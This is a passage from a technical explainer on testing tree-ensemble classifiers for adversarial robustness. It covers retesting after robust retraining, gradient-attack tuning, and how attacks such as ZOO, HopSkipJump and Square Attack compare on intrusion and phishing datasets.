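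The 2023 method prunes an ordinary ensemble until its thresholds are far enough apart. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* reports that this usually increased robustness, with a limited loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the three-tree example, where spreading out the thresholds stopped one change from affecting every tree. But the spacing depends on $\epsilon$, so an ensemble built for one budget may no longer be fast to verify at a larger one.

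### Retesting the new model

Retraining changes the thresholds, so the tester has to repeat most of the original work:

1. Measure both models' ordinary accuracy on the same held-out inputs. Use separate validation data to choose the training budget and the attack settings.
2. Retune the temperature for the new model.
3. Attack the new model from scratch, with the same validity rules and at several budgets, including some larger than the training budget.
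4. Add attacks that played no part in training, and count an input as a failure if any of them succeeds.
5. Run a verifier or exact solver on a random sample of the inputs that survive.

Retuning the sigmoid width matters because robust training tends to move thresholds away from the data. In the six-point example, the input 0.64 is 0.02 from the old threshold and 0.24 from the new one. The rule of thumb sets the width to 0.65 times the distance to the threshold, which is 0.013 for the old model. The new threshold is more than 18 of those widths away, so the computed gradient rounds to zero. The input is still vulnerable with a budget of 0.3, but the attack would never move it. A width of about 0.16 would restore the gradient.

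Replaying the old adversarial examples isn't enough either. Moving 0.64 to 0.62 flips the old model's label. The new model classifies 0.62 correctly but still fails at 0.4. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows a similar effect with single trees of comparable accuracy. Adversarial examples made for the best tree worked least well on the trees whose predictions differed most from that tree's. A new model can therefore pass a replay test just because it differs from the old one.

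Attacks left out of training help show whether the improvement is general. On UNSW-NB15, the retrained XGBoost model's index also rose by 0.045 under ZOO, the finite-difference attack, and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, the label-only attack. Rajhans and Khawarev reasonably take this as a sign that the boundary itself became more robust. The evidence is weaker for the forest on the same data. Its index rose by 0.156 under Square Attack but by only 0.006 under ZOO, and didn't change under HopSkipJump.

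A weak attack can reverse the conclusion about whether retraining helped. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after retraining, while its index under Square Attack doubled. A tester who used only ZOO would have rejected the better model. The retrained model's thresholds may have been easier for ZOO's queries to cross.
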